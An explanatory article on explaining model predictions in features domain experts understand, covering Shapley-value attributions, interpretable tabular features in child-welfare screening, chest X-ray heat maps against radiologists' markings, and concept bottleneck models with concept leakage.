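# Explaining model predictions in features that domain experts understand

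## What it means to explain a prediction in an expert's terms

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that studies why a model produced a particular output. A model is a program that has learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Most current models are too large for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction by reading the program, so researchers have built methods that produce an explanation alongside the prediction. But a model works with pixels, fragments of words or database rows, and an explanation in those terms rarely matches how a doctor or a lawyer thinks through a case.

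*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for explanations that language models write, opens with an example like this. A 37-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C) and a fast heart rate. Two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. One model's explanation cites the patient's age and visible distress, while the other's cites the temperature, the heart rate and a positive screen for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). The screen is positive if the patient meets at least two of four criteria: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, fast breathing or low carbon dioxide in the blood, and an abnormally high or low white cell count. This patient's fever and heart rate are therefore enough.

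An emergency physician can check the fever explanation by looking up both readings and running the checklist herself. The age explanation is much less useful to her. The criteria that medical experts vetted for this task treat age as a warning sign from 65 upwards, so 37 is if anything reassuring. The model also could not have observed visible distress, because its input is a list of timed measurements and medications from the first two hours of the visit. Yet both predictions were right, so checking accuracy alone would not distinguish the two models. When Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models on seven tasks, they found no consistent link between how often a model was right and how well its explanations matched expert criteria.

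A feature is one item of information that a model receives or computes. In the sepsis task, each feature is one timed entry in the record, such as a heart rate of 118. A concept is a named property that a human can recognise in the input, such as "fever", and several entries may be relevant to it. A feature attribution is a method that scores each feature's contribution to one prediction. A written explanation is prose, which in T-FIX the language model writes in the same reply as the prediction. The two kinds of explanation go wrong in different ways because a written explanation can mention anything, including a distressed look that nobody recorded, while an attribution can only score the model's features.

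### How an attribution method arrives at its scores

The scores are easy to find for a simple model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each feature's contribution is exactly its weight times the patient's value (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). This doesn't work for larger models, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others. Many researchers therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

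Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the amount the profit rises when she joins a group of colleagues, averaged over all the groups she might have joined. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this share as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their widely used method, SHAP, on this calculation, with the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit.

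In an invented example, a model estimates sepsis risk from two features, temperature and heart rate. To "remove" a feature, the method replaces the patient's value with that of a reference patient, here someone with a normal temperature and heart rate.

| Temperature | Heart rate | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6°F (reference) | 75 (reference) | 10% |
| 102°F (patient) | 75 (reference) | 30% |
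| 98.6°F (reference) | 118 (patient) | 20% |
| 102°F (patient) | 118 (patient) | 60% |

We can add the patient's values in two orders. If we add temperature first, it raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, and heart rate then raises it to 60%, so temperature contributes 20 percentage points and heart rate 30. If we add heart rate first, it contributes 10 points and temperature contributes 40. On average, temperature contributes 30 points and heart rate 20, which add up to the 50-point difference between the reference patient's 10% and this patient's 60%.

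With more features the principle is the same. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have reference values. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$; with two features, it is always one half. The number of sets $S$ doubles with every added feature, so practical programs estimate the sum or use the structure of a particular type of model to avoid computing every term.

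The formula is appealing because, among methods whose scores add up, only the Shapley value has all three properties that Lundberg and Lee asked for. The total must match the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

The result does not specify what the reference should be, and the scores depend heavily on it. Suppose the reference patient in the invented example also had a temperature of 102°F, as a typical patient on a fever ward might. The model and the patient are unchanged, but temperature now scores zero and heart rate scores 30. Chen and colleagues give a starker case, in which a model uses height, weight and gender and the reference value of every feature is zero. A man's gender scores zero if the developer codes male as 0, but −10 if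 the developer codes male as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. It is common to average over many reference patients, which requires choosing which patients to include. Averaging only over patients who resemble the present one in the features already added spreads credit among correlated features, even ones the model does not use. Fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together, so a model that used temperature alone could still show a score for heart rate.

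More important for an expert reader, the formula takes the list of features, $F$, as given and cannot improve it. In the invented example, fever alone adds 20 points, heart rate alone adds 10, and the two together add 50. The extra 20 points come from the combination, which a clinician would call a positive SIRS screen. The Shapley value splits those points equally between the two readings, and "positive SIRS screen" gets its own score only if someone has included it in $F$.

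This loss is small with two features but much larger for the other medical inputs in T-FIX. A frame of surgical video measures 640 by 360 pixels, so an attribution over the raw values would return 230,400 scores. For a two-minute heart trace with 500 samples a second, it would return 60,000. No surgeon or cardiologist reasons about a single pixel or sample. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) observe in *The FIX Benchmark* that attribution methods commonly assume that the user can already interpret the features, which is typically true only when there are few of them.

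### Expert features

Jin and colleagues use the term "expert feature" for what an explanation should list. An expert feature groups related low-level features into a unit that a person can understand, and the grouping matches what experts know about the task. Formally, a group is a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each low-level feature in the group and a zero for each feature outside it. In gallbladder surgery, a good group might contain all the pixels of one organ, because surgeons discuss where it is safe to cut in terms of organs and anatomical landmarks.

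Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. A square patch in the middle of the surgical image groups neighbouring pixels, but if it covers half the gallbladder and a piece of the liver, it doesn't correspond to anything a surgeon would name. Grouping matters less when the input is already close to the terms an expert uses. A temperature reading is a single feature that a physician uses directly, so it can reasonably count as an expert feature without grouping.

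The patient's age, 37, is not an expert feature here because knowledge of sepsis gives a physician no reason to treat that age as a sign of danger. She understands what the number means and would want to know it for many other decisions. Whether a feature is an expert feature therefore depends on the task as well as the profession, and a list that suits one prediction may not suit another in the same hospital.

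### Four questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation can use good features and still be poor. The physician may want to know whether it is faithful (true of how the model reached its prediction), plausible (convincing to a reader), aligned with experts (matching what they consider relevant to the task), and useful for the decision she has to make.

The literature does not use these terms uniformly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the same word for agreement with an expert's own marking of the image, which is closer to expert alignment. Plausibility in the first sense depends on the reader, so an explanation can convince someone who does not know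 the field without matching what the field considers relevant. For example, "visible distress" might well persuade a patient's relative, but it matches none of the sepsis criteria, and it cannot be a faithful explanation because the model never received that observation.

Suppose the model really had relied on the patient's age, because of some accident in the hospital records it learned from. An explanation that named age would then be faithful but badly aligned. It would still be useful, because the physician would learn that a correct prediction rested on a poor reason. Lago and colleagues describe an equivalent case in imaging, where a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the background of the scan. A heat map (an image coloured by attribution score) that highlights the background agrees poorly with an expert's outline of the tumour, but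 it accurately describes a flawed model.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose the second model had responded to the number of entries in the record, because nurses measure a worrying patient more often, but had still produced its sentence about fever, heart rate and SIRS. Every physician would accept the sentence, even though it misdescribed how the model made its prediction. A physician might then go on trusting the model on a busy night when nobody had time to take many readings. Jacovi and Goldberg see this risk in systems where a separate component learns from human-written examples to put a model's decision into words. Such training favours plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to the model. They argue that even a careful reader can't catch the problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not have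 needed it. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from tests on the model itself, and they expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree.

An explanation can also be faithful and aligned without being useful. The expert criteria for sepsis include an early order for antibiotics or blood cultures, because it shows that a clinician already suspects serious infection. An explanation that named the order could meet both conditions and still tell the physician who placed it nothing new. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case where an explanation is useful but not faithful. Their hypothetical system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with how the model worked. The example is contrived,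 but it shows that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness.

Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can establish whether an explanation is useful, for instance by comparing their accuracy or speed with and without it. Because such studies are expensive, they would first screen explanation methods on existing data, checking whether similar inputs yield similar explanations, then whether the explanations agree with experts, and then whether they are faithful to the model. Screening is sensible, but this order is risky. A method that accurately exposed a flawed model would do badly on agreement with experts, and anyone following the procedure strictly would drop it before testing its faithfulness. Their own example of the scan background suggests that low agreement with experts should sometimes prompt a closer look at the model before anyone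 discards the method.

### Medicine and law

This matters more in medicine and law than in film recommendation, because the person reading the explanation has years of training and can compare the model's judgement with her own. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats it as a clinical requirement that an explanation let users verify decisions and find possible errors. Experts also have to justify their decisions. A physician who sends a patient home must be able to defend the decision to colleagues, and they cannot examine her reasons if all she can tell them is that the model put the risk at 10%. An expert can check a reason only if it is given in terms her profession uses, such as blood pressure for a physician or perhaps, for a lawyer, a legal factor, which is a recurring pattern of facts that favours one side. Without such terms she can only accept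 the prediction or ignore it, and if she accepts it she risks over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. Jin and colleagues point to known cases of wrongful imprisonment that followed from over-reliance. An explanation in professional terms can still mislead if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may base her ruling on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

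## Checking whether the available features mean anything to the expert

An attribution method scores whatever features the model uses, so using one to explain a prediction assumes that the reader knows what those features mean. This assumption seems safest for tabular data, where every column has a name, so tables are a good place to start testing it. If experts have trouble understanding named columns, they will probably have trouble with pixels too.

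### A simple model that still confused its users

In the United States, anyone who suspects child abuse can report it, and a team of screeners then decides whether to send an investigator. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a predictive model. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years and turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. It is a linear regression on 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court records. Linear models are the easiest kind to explain, so if screeners found an explanation confusing, the model's complexity was not the reason.

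The researchers built a tool that lists each feature beside its SHAP score, with a red bar if the feature raises the risk and a blue one if it lowers it. They replaced the word "feature" with "factor", the term screeners use. Thirteen screeners then completed 73 case reviews with the tool, using synthetic data, and found the list helpful in 91.8% of them. No other display in the tool was found helpful in more than 21%. So the screeners wanted feature scores, and their complaints were about the features themselves. One screener saw that missing birth dates for both parents had a long blue bar, "which I can't imagine is protective". A child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes/no features for age bands, and these could seem to contradict each other.

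In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) attribute most of the screeners' confusion and distrust in this case to the features, rather than to details of the model or the type of explanation. Some features seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, such as those about a family getting food aid. Others were awkwardly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

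The claim that features mattered most has only small numbers behind it. When the 2021 study asked screeners what had affected their trust, only 12 of the answers that the researchers sorted gave reasons for distrust. In three, screeners complained that the model ignored something important, and in another three that the score clashed with their own judgement. Two answers cited odd weights, two cited confusing information, and two asked for more information. The most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with the screener's intuition. The claim is therefore the researchers' judgement after a year of watching and listening, and I would not treat it as a measurement. It is much safer to conclude only that a linear model with plainly named features can still baffle the people who use it.

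### Other fields, and what the literature means by "interpretable"

Zytek and her co-authors had seen similar problems in four other fields. In online education, instructors and course designers found broad concepts such as participation more useful than the separate counts behind them. In cybersecurity, the task was to detect malware that generates long lists of web domains and tries each one until it reaches its operator. The model's features included the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the domain names, but the analysts preferred the raw log entries because they had to inspect the particular domains anyway.

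In heart surgery, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience worked with models that predicted five types of complication. They found some features that summarised a signal, such as an average pulse, harder to interpret than the signal itself. In satellite monitoring, six experts needed to know which readings on a chart were real and which software had filled in.

The instructors wanted details combined into broader features, while the clinicians and security analysts wanted the detail restored. No single level of detail will suit all of these experts, and a developer is unlikely to guess which level each group wants without asking.

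She won't find much help in the literature either. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals, from 2015 onwards, and found 106 machine learning papers that mention interpretable features or use an equivalent phrase. 47 papers used the phrase without explaining it, and 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, though only 18 of those 49 offered a concrete definition. Across all 106, just 30 gave any definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability with users. That study gave 35 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, the formula for each feature and asked them to calculate its value from new data. This tests whether someone can follow a formula, but a person could pass without knowing whether the feature matters. The search will also have missed relevant papers that use other words, such as "concept", so the literature probably offers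 a little more help than these counts suggest.

### Seven properties to check

Zytek and colleagues propose splitting "interpretable" into separate properties. Seven of them concern the person reading the explanation, and a developer can use them as a checklist.

| Property | Question for the expert | Failing feature | Repaired feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Do you know every word and code in the name? | M_miss_DOB | Mother is missing date of birth |
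| Human-worded | Is this how you would put it? | Child has siblings: FALSE | Child has no siblings |
| Understandable | Does it refer to something real that you can reason about? | log(humidity) | Humidity |
| Meaningful | Can you see why it would be related to the outcome? | Parents' dates of birth are missing | Number of past referrals |
| Abstract concept | Does it gather details into an idea that your field uses? | Hours of video watched and homework attempts, listed separately | Participation |
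| Trackable | Can you get from it to the raw data? | Average heart rate on its own | Average heart rate beside the original trace |
| Simulatable | Could you recalculate it yourself? | Test grade over time | Latest test grade minus the average grade |

Some properties in the table imply others. A human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable. But a feature can be easy to understand without being trackable or simulatable. In the paper's running example of predicting a car's top speed, people immediately understand "quality", an abstract concept that combines several features, but they can't trace it to the raw data or recalculate it. "Participation" has the same weakness unless the instructor can see what went into it.

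Few users need all seven properties. For child-welfare screening, the researchers chose meaningful, understandable and human-worded features, because screeners trust their own procedure and mainly want the model to point out what they have missed. For surgery, they put simulatable features first, because clinicians are used to seeing the full record. The researchers call their list partial, and it leaves out, for instance, whether the expert can do anything about a feature, which a physician will care about when choosing a treatment.

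### Why a readable name is not enough

Many developers would stop after the first row. They might say that a trained professional will manage if every column has a plain English name. Some of the literature is no more demanding. Of the 30 papers that gave a definition, seven counted features as interpretable if humans had selected or engineered them, or if they resembled features humans had selected. The child-welfare features already met that standard. People had picked them by hand and described them in ordinary language.

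Rewording a feature in plain language does not guarantee that it will mean anything to the expert. The screener understood "M_miss_DOB" once it was written as a sentence about the parents, but could not see how a birth date missing from a form would make a child safer, and no rewording can explain that connection.

Perhaps a county is less likely to hold birth dates for parents it has never dealt with, and these families have fewer removals. If this guess is right, the feature would be a proxy for past contact with the agency, and the model would start making mistakes as soon as the office changed how it fills in forms. Zytek and colleagues make a similar point with car colour, which could predict top speed if fast cars happened to come in similar colours.

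Developers need not delete every feature that puzzles an expert. That an expert sees no connection is weak evidence that none exists, and the researchers warn that a model confined to features people already find meaningful may lose accuracy and miss real patterns. A better response is to find out where the feature's predictive power comes from and how much accuracy the model loses without it. If the loss is negligible, there is little reason to keep a feature that undermines trust.

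### Repairing features in a table

The other rows are easier to fix, because most of their failures come from things developers do to data to suit the model. Many models work better when all the numbers are on a similar scale, so a developer standardises them by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. An explanation that displays the result might tell a physician that her patient's heart rate is +2.1. Suppose the average in the training data was 80 beats a minute and the standard deviation was 18. Reversing the calculation gives

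$$80 + 2.1 \times 18 = 117.8,$$

or about 118 beats a minute, which she recognises at once as a fast pulse. The attribution score stays the same, because only the label has changed. The exception is where the relative position means something to the expert, as it does to a paediatrician reading a growth chart.

One-hot encoding produces the odd TRUE and FALSE lines. Many models can't accept a category such as "wilderness area: Rawah", so the developer replaces it with one yes/no column for each possible area, and the explanation then scores every column separately. The developer can fix this by showing the category once, with the sum of its columns' scores. The 2021 team did this for the duplicated age features. In an invented case, a baby's numeric age might contribute −0.2, the line "child is less than 1 year old" +1.5, and the remaining age bands a total of +0.1. A screener would see age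 both raising and lowering the risk. The merged line would read "Age: under 1 year, +1.4". Adding the scores is exact for a linear model like the county's. Where features interact, the sum can differ from the score age would get as a single feature, so it is safer to merge the columns before calculating the scores.

Developers also divide numbers into bands, often of equal width. In a public forest cover dataset that the 2022 paper uses as an example, equal bands put a site at 3,179 metres in the group "2,525 to 3,192 metres", which means little to an ecologist. Bands based on meaning put it in the subalpine zone. Screeners likewise relied on age groups that follow child development, such as infant and toddler. For sepsis, the SIRS checklist provides a heart rate boundary of 90 beats a minute. Banding loses detail, since heart rates of 91 and 140 fall in the same band.

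Many models can't handle missing values, so developers fill them in, often with the average. This is called imputation. In the heart-rate example, a patient whose pulse wasn't measured would get a standardised value of 0, which converts back to 80 beats a minute. The physician would see a normal reading that nobody took, so the explanation should mark such values as filled in.

A link to the raw data helps when a summary is accurate but omits details the expert needs. An average heart rate of 80 could come from a steady pulse or from one that swung between 50 and 110, and a clinician would treat those patients differently.

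Most of these repairs restore information, but combining features can hide it. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises its risk estimate for Black defendants. If a developer combined race with other features under the label "socioeconomic factors", the explanation would look simpler but hide what a judge most needed to know, that race affects the prediction. Anyone checking an explanation with combined features should ask to see what each one contains.

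### Pixels and tokens

All the repairs so far return a feature to a form that had meaning before the developer changed it. A heart rate given as +2.1, for example, was originally in beats per minute. A single pixel never had such a form. Undoing the scaling for one pixel of a chest X-ray might give a brightness of 143 at row 212, column 340. The radiologist can read that value and trace it to the image, but she can't use it, because the same brightness could belong to a rib, fluid or a wire, and she can only tell which from the surrounding pixels. Sorting pixels into dark, medium and light would not help either.

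Text features are slightly easier to interpret. Language models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and software can rejoin the fragments. But a whole word may still mean little by itself. If an attribution highlights "fever" in the note "no fever since Tuesday", the physician can't tell whether the model accounted for the "no". Zytek and colleagues left images and text out of their checklist because they thought these needed a separate discussion.

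### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

For images, developers usually avoid the problem by showing a heat map and letting the expert, such as a radiologist, group the bright areas by eye. This works only if the bright areas correspond to something she would recognise as evidence, which researchers can test by asking radiologists to mark the evidence in the same images.

The standard reference, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each finding. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative spot, which gave a human score for comparison. Grad-CAM was the best method overall. It uses a late layer of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse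 grid, and highlights the cells that most raise the network's score for the finding.

The researchers used two measures. Overlap is the area two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is more lenient, counting how often the brightest point falls anywhere inside the reference outline. They counted only images where the model had correctly detected the finding, so its missed diagnoses didn't lower the heat maps' scores. Grad-CAM still did worse than the human benchmark, by roughly a quarter on overlap and by 29.4% on hit rate. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9% below the radiologists'. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

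The model's accuracy did not indicate how good its map was. The model scored 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's brightest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Saliency maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, reused the radiologist benchmark with two networks. Across 520 findings, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The convolutional network's hit rate varied widely. It was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two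 hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and in a predictable place, so even a blurry map is very likely to hit it.

Some developers report much better agreement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of lesions averaged 0.72 over 912 images, and the hit rate was 0.91. This result is strong, but it comes from the developers' own test of one model on one disease. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps, all from correct predictions, at an average of 4.39 out of 5. Covering only part of the expected area could still count in a map's favour. It is easier to find a map reasonable after seeing it than to mark the same spot independently, so I put more weight on the comparisons with separate markings.

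Eye movements are a poor alternative to outlines for judging heat maps, because experts' gaze patterns barely agree with one another. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), the similarity between one radiologist's gaze and her colleagues' was 0.632, and the best Grad-CAM map reached 0.437. Once the researchers corrected for everyone's tendency to look at the middle of the image, the similarity between radiologists fell to 0.028.

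When a map and a radiologist disagree, the model may have used the wrong part of the image, as the classifier that relied on the scan's background did, or the map may misrepresent a model that used the right part. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which. Recent evidence supports both explanations. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), covering the area that radiologists had marked changed only 17% to 28% of the answers from models that did use the image, so those models often based their answers on something else.

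Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, isolated the second possibility. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly, then used an image editor to remove the finding from the marked area. If the model changed its answer, but didn't change it when they edited the rest of the image instead, they could be fairly confident that the marked area was driving the answer. A good map should highlight that area, but none of the 11 existing methods they ran on six models did so reliably. When the models answered directly, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the marked area was 34.5% on one dataset, 20.3% on another and 8.5% on a third. The existing method with the highest overlap on the first dataset, at 39.2%, covered 99.9% of the marked area, but only by highlighting so much of the image that a radiologist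 would learn almost nothing from its map.

In the one attempt covered here, training a model on radiologists' attention did not bring its Grad-CAM maps closer to that attention. *CheXthought* (2026) trained a model with the coordinates of places radiologists had attended to, then compared its maps with human attention on 300 new X-rays. The average correlation was 0.083 without this training and −0.004 with it.

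A radiologist could try distrusting the model whenever the map highlights something clearly irrelevant. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the picture. At the training hospital, this measure was no better than chance at separating the convolutional network's correct positive calls from its false alarms. The network's own confidence was somewhat better. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive calls were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%. The test is crude, since a map can be centred on the chest and still highlight the wrong lung. But checking for highlights outside the chest helped little, even though those are the blatant errors a busy reader would be most likely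 to catch.

Even a map that matched the radiologist's outline would only show her where the evidence was. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the radiology model's maps show the regions that informed an answer and do not outline the disease. A bright patch at the base of a lung could mean that the model had detected fluid, collapsed tissue or the tip of a tube, and she would have to guess which. Xiong and colleagues partly address this with a method that divides the X-ray into named regions and then measures how much the answer depends on each. The method raised the overlap on their first dataset to 54.3%. It also gives the radiologist a named region, such as "left lung", instead of a coloured blur, but she would still want to know what the model had found there.

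## Obtaining features that experts recognise

To give the radiologist a named finding instead of a region, developers must link the model's inputs to terms used in her field. They can pay experts to label thousands of examples, or have software search for groups and patterns and ask experts to review the results. Labels are expensive, but features found without them can be misnamed in ways an expert is unlikely to notice.

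### Labels from dermatologists

Dermatologists already share a fairly exact vocabulary for describing lesions. For instance, a plaque is a raised lesion more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, and one that reaches 1 cm in height is a nodule. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) used this vocabulary to create training data. Two dermatologists chose 48 concepts covering the shape, texture and colour of lesions, and one dermatologist with six years' experience then marked which were present in each image. The dataset has 3,230 images from online atlases and 656 from a collection in which biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis, so labelling all 48 concepts in each image required about 186,500 yes-or-no judgements.

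Even with this much labelling, only 22 of the concepts appear in at least 50 of the atlas images, and the researchers used only those 22 in their experiments. They had picked the images at random, so anyone studying rare findings would have to search for cases that show them.

Disagreement between experts is a sign of poor labels, and a developer can measure it before training. One dermatologist reviewed the labels on 323 images and accepted 97.6% of them. This check was lenient because the reviewer saw the existing labels and only had to agree. In a stricter check, two dermatologists labelled 956 images independently and matched the original labels 94% of the time.

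If that figure counts the concepts that everyone left blank, it makes the labels look more reliable than they are. The images in the first check had about three concepts each. Two dermatologists who each marked three different concepts, with none in common, would still agree on 42 of the 48 concepts, or 87.5%. Reporting agreement for each concept, counting only images where at least one person marked it, would be more informative.

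### Concept bottleneck models

The obvious use for such labels is to make the model predict them on the way to its answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into a concept stage and a prediction stage. The concept stage, $g$, takes an image $x$ and estimates a value for each concept. The prediction stage, $f$, takes only those values and produces the answer:

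$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The concept values form a bottleneck because the prediction stage never receives the image. If the model predicts severe arthritis, the reason must be in those values, which a doctor can read.

The main experiment used 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis. Radiologists had graded ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, as well as the overall severity on a scale from 0 to 3. A standard network that predicted severity directly had a root mean squared error of 0.441. This measures the typical error in grades, giving more weight to large errors. The best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418, so passing everything through the radiologists' concepts did not reduce accuracy. One of them matched the standard network's accuracy using about a quarter of the training data.

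The knee task was unusually favourable because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the severity grade, so the list contains most of what the prediction stage needs. Koh and colleagues also tried to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. On that task, the standard network misclassified 17.5% of photographs and the bottleneck models misclassified 19.9% to 24.3%. Many clinical predictions are probably more like the bird task than the knee task, since no short checklist determines whether a patient will survive intensive care.

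A bottleneck also lets a doctor correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, she can set that concept to zero, and the prediction stage recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the readings in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, so the experiment doesn't account for wrong corrections or for mistakes that a busy radiologist would miss. A correction also changes only the model's estimate, so it doesn't show whether treating a bone spur would make the arthritis milder.

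A developer can add the concepts to a network that is already trained. Daneshjou and colleagues did this with a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. For each of the 22 common concepts, they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to separate 50 images with the concept from 50 without. A linear model then made the prediction from the 22 concept scores. On the biopsy-confirmed images, performance rose from 0.595 to 0.639, but both results are poor, since 0.5 is chance. They had also fitted the linear model to 2,787 atlas images, and this extra training may explain the gain equally well.

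A dermatologist can inspect the weights. Ulcers (+1.19) and visible small blood vessels (+1.02) pushed the prediction towards cancer, as she would expect. Scars (−0.71) pushed it towards benign, which should worry her, because a cancer can return beside the scar left when an earlier one was removed.

How well corrections work depends on how the developer trains the two stages. If each stage learns separately from the experts' labels, corrections help most. If the stages learn together, predictions are usually better before anyone corrects them. Joint training minimises

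$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the knees, replacing the model's concept values with the radiologists' readings made the predictions slightly worse.

### Concept leakage

Correcting concept values can make predictions worse if the values also carried information beyond the concepts they are named for, because the corrections erase it. Researchers call the presence of this extra information leakage.

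*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. For example (the numbers are invented), the model might learn to output a grade of 0.97 for an aggressive tumour that has spread and 0.91 for one that has not. A clinician would read both as "high grade", but the prediction stage can use the difference. If the clinician corrected a mistaken grade to 1, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

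Leakage doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then had a model separate odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so the expected accuracy was 50%. The model reached 69%, although its concept stage had never trained on the odd-or-even task. The concept stage outputs probabilities that vary slightly with the shape of the digit, and the prediction stage learned to use this variation.

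An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse. In a synthetic task that depended on three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues labelled only two. A network using the true values of those two scored 0.875 (1 is perfect), while the bottleneck model scored 0.999, because its values for the two concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not fix this. The slot didn't reliably represent that concept, and it sometimes held information about the other two.

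### Detecting and reducing leakage

One way to test for leakage is to replace all the concept values with the true values and see whether accuracy drops. Reading the concept values will not reveal leakage, because they can all be correct even when it is present. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both scored 1.000 for accuracy on the concepts and on the task in a set of synthetic images. After the replacement, one was as accurate as a prediction stage trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a drop like this always indicates leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't prove that there is none.

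Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$ and estimated value $\hat{c}_i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer $y$. If the true tumour grade removed 20% of the uncertainty about treatment and the model's grade value removed 35%, the score would be 0.15. A companion score measures how much extra information the concepts carry about one another. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and the loss of accuracy after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was weakest for skin lesions, the only medical dataset, so a hospital should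 run the correction test as well.

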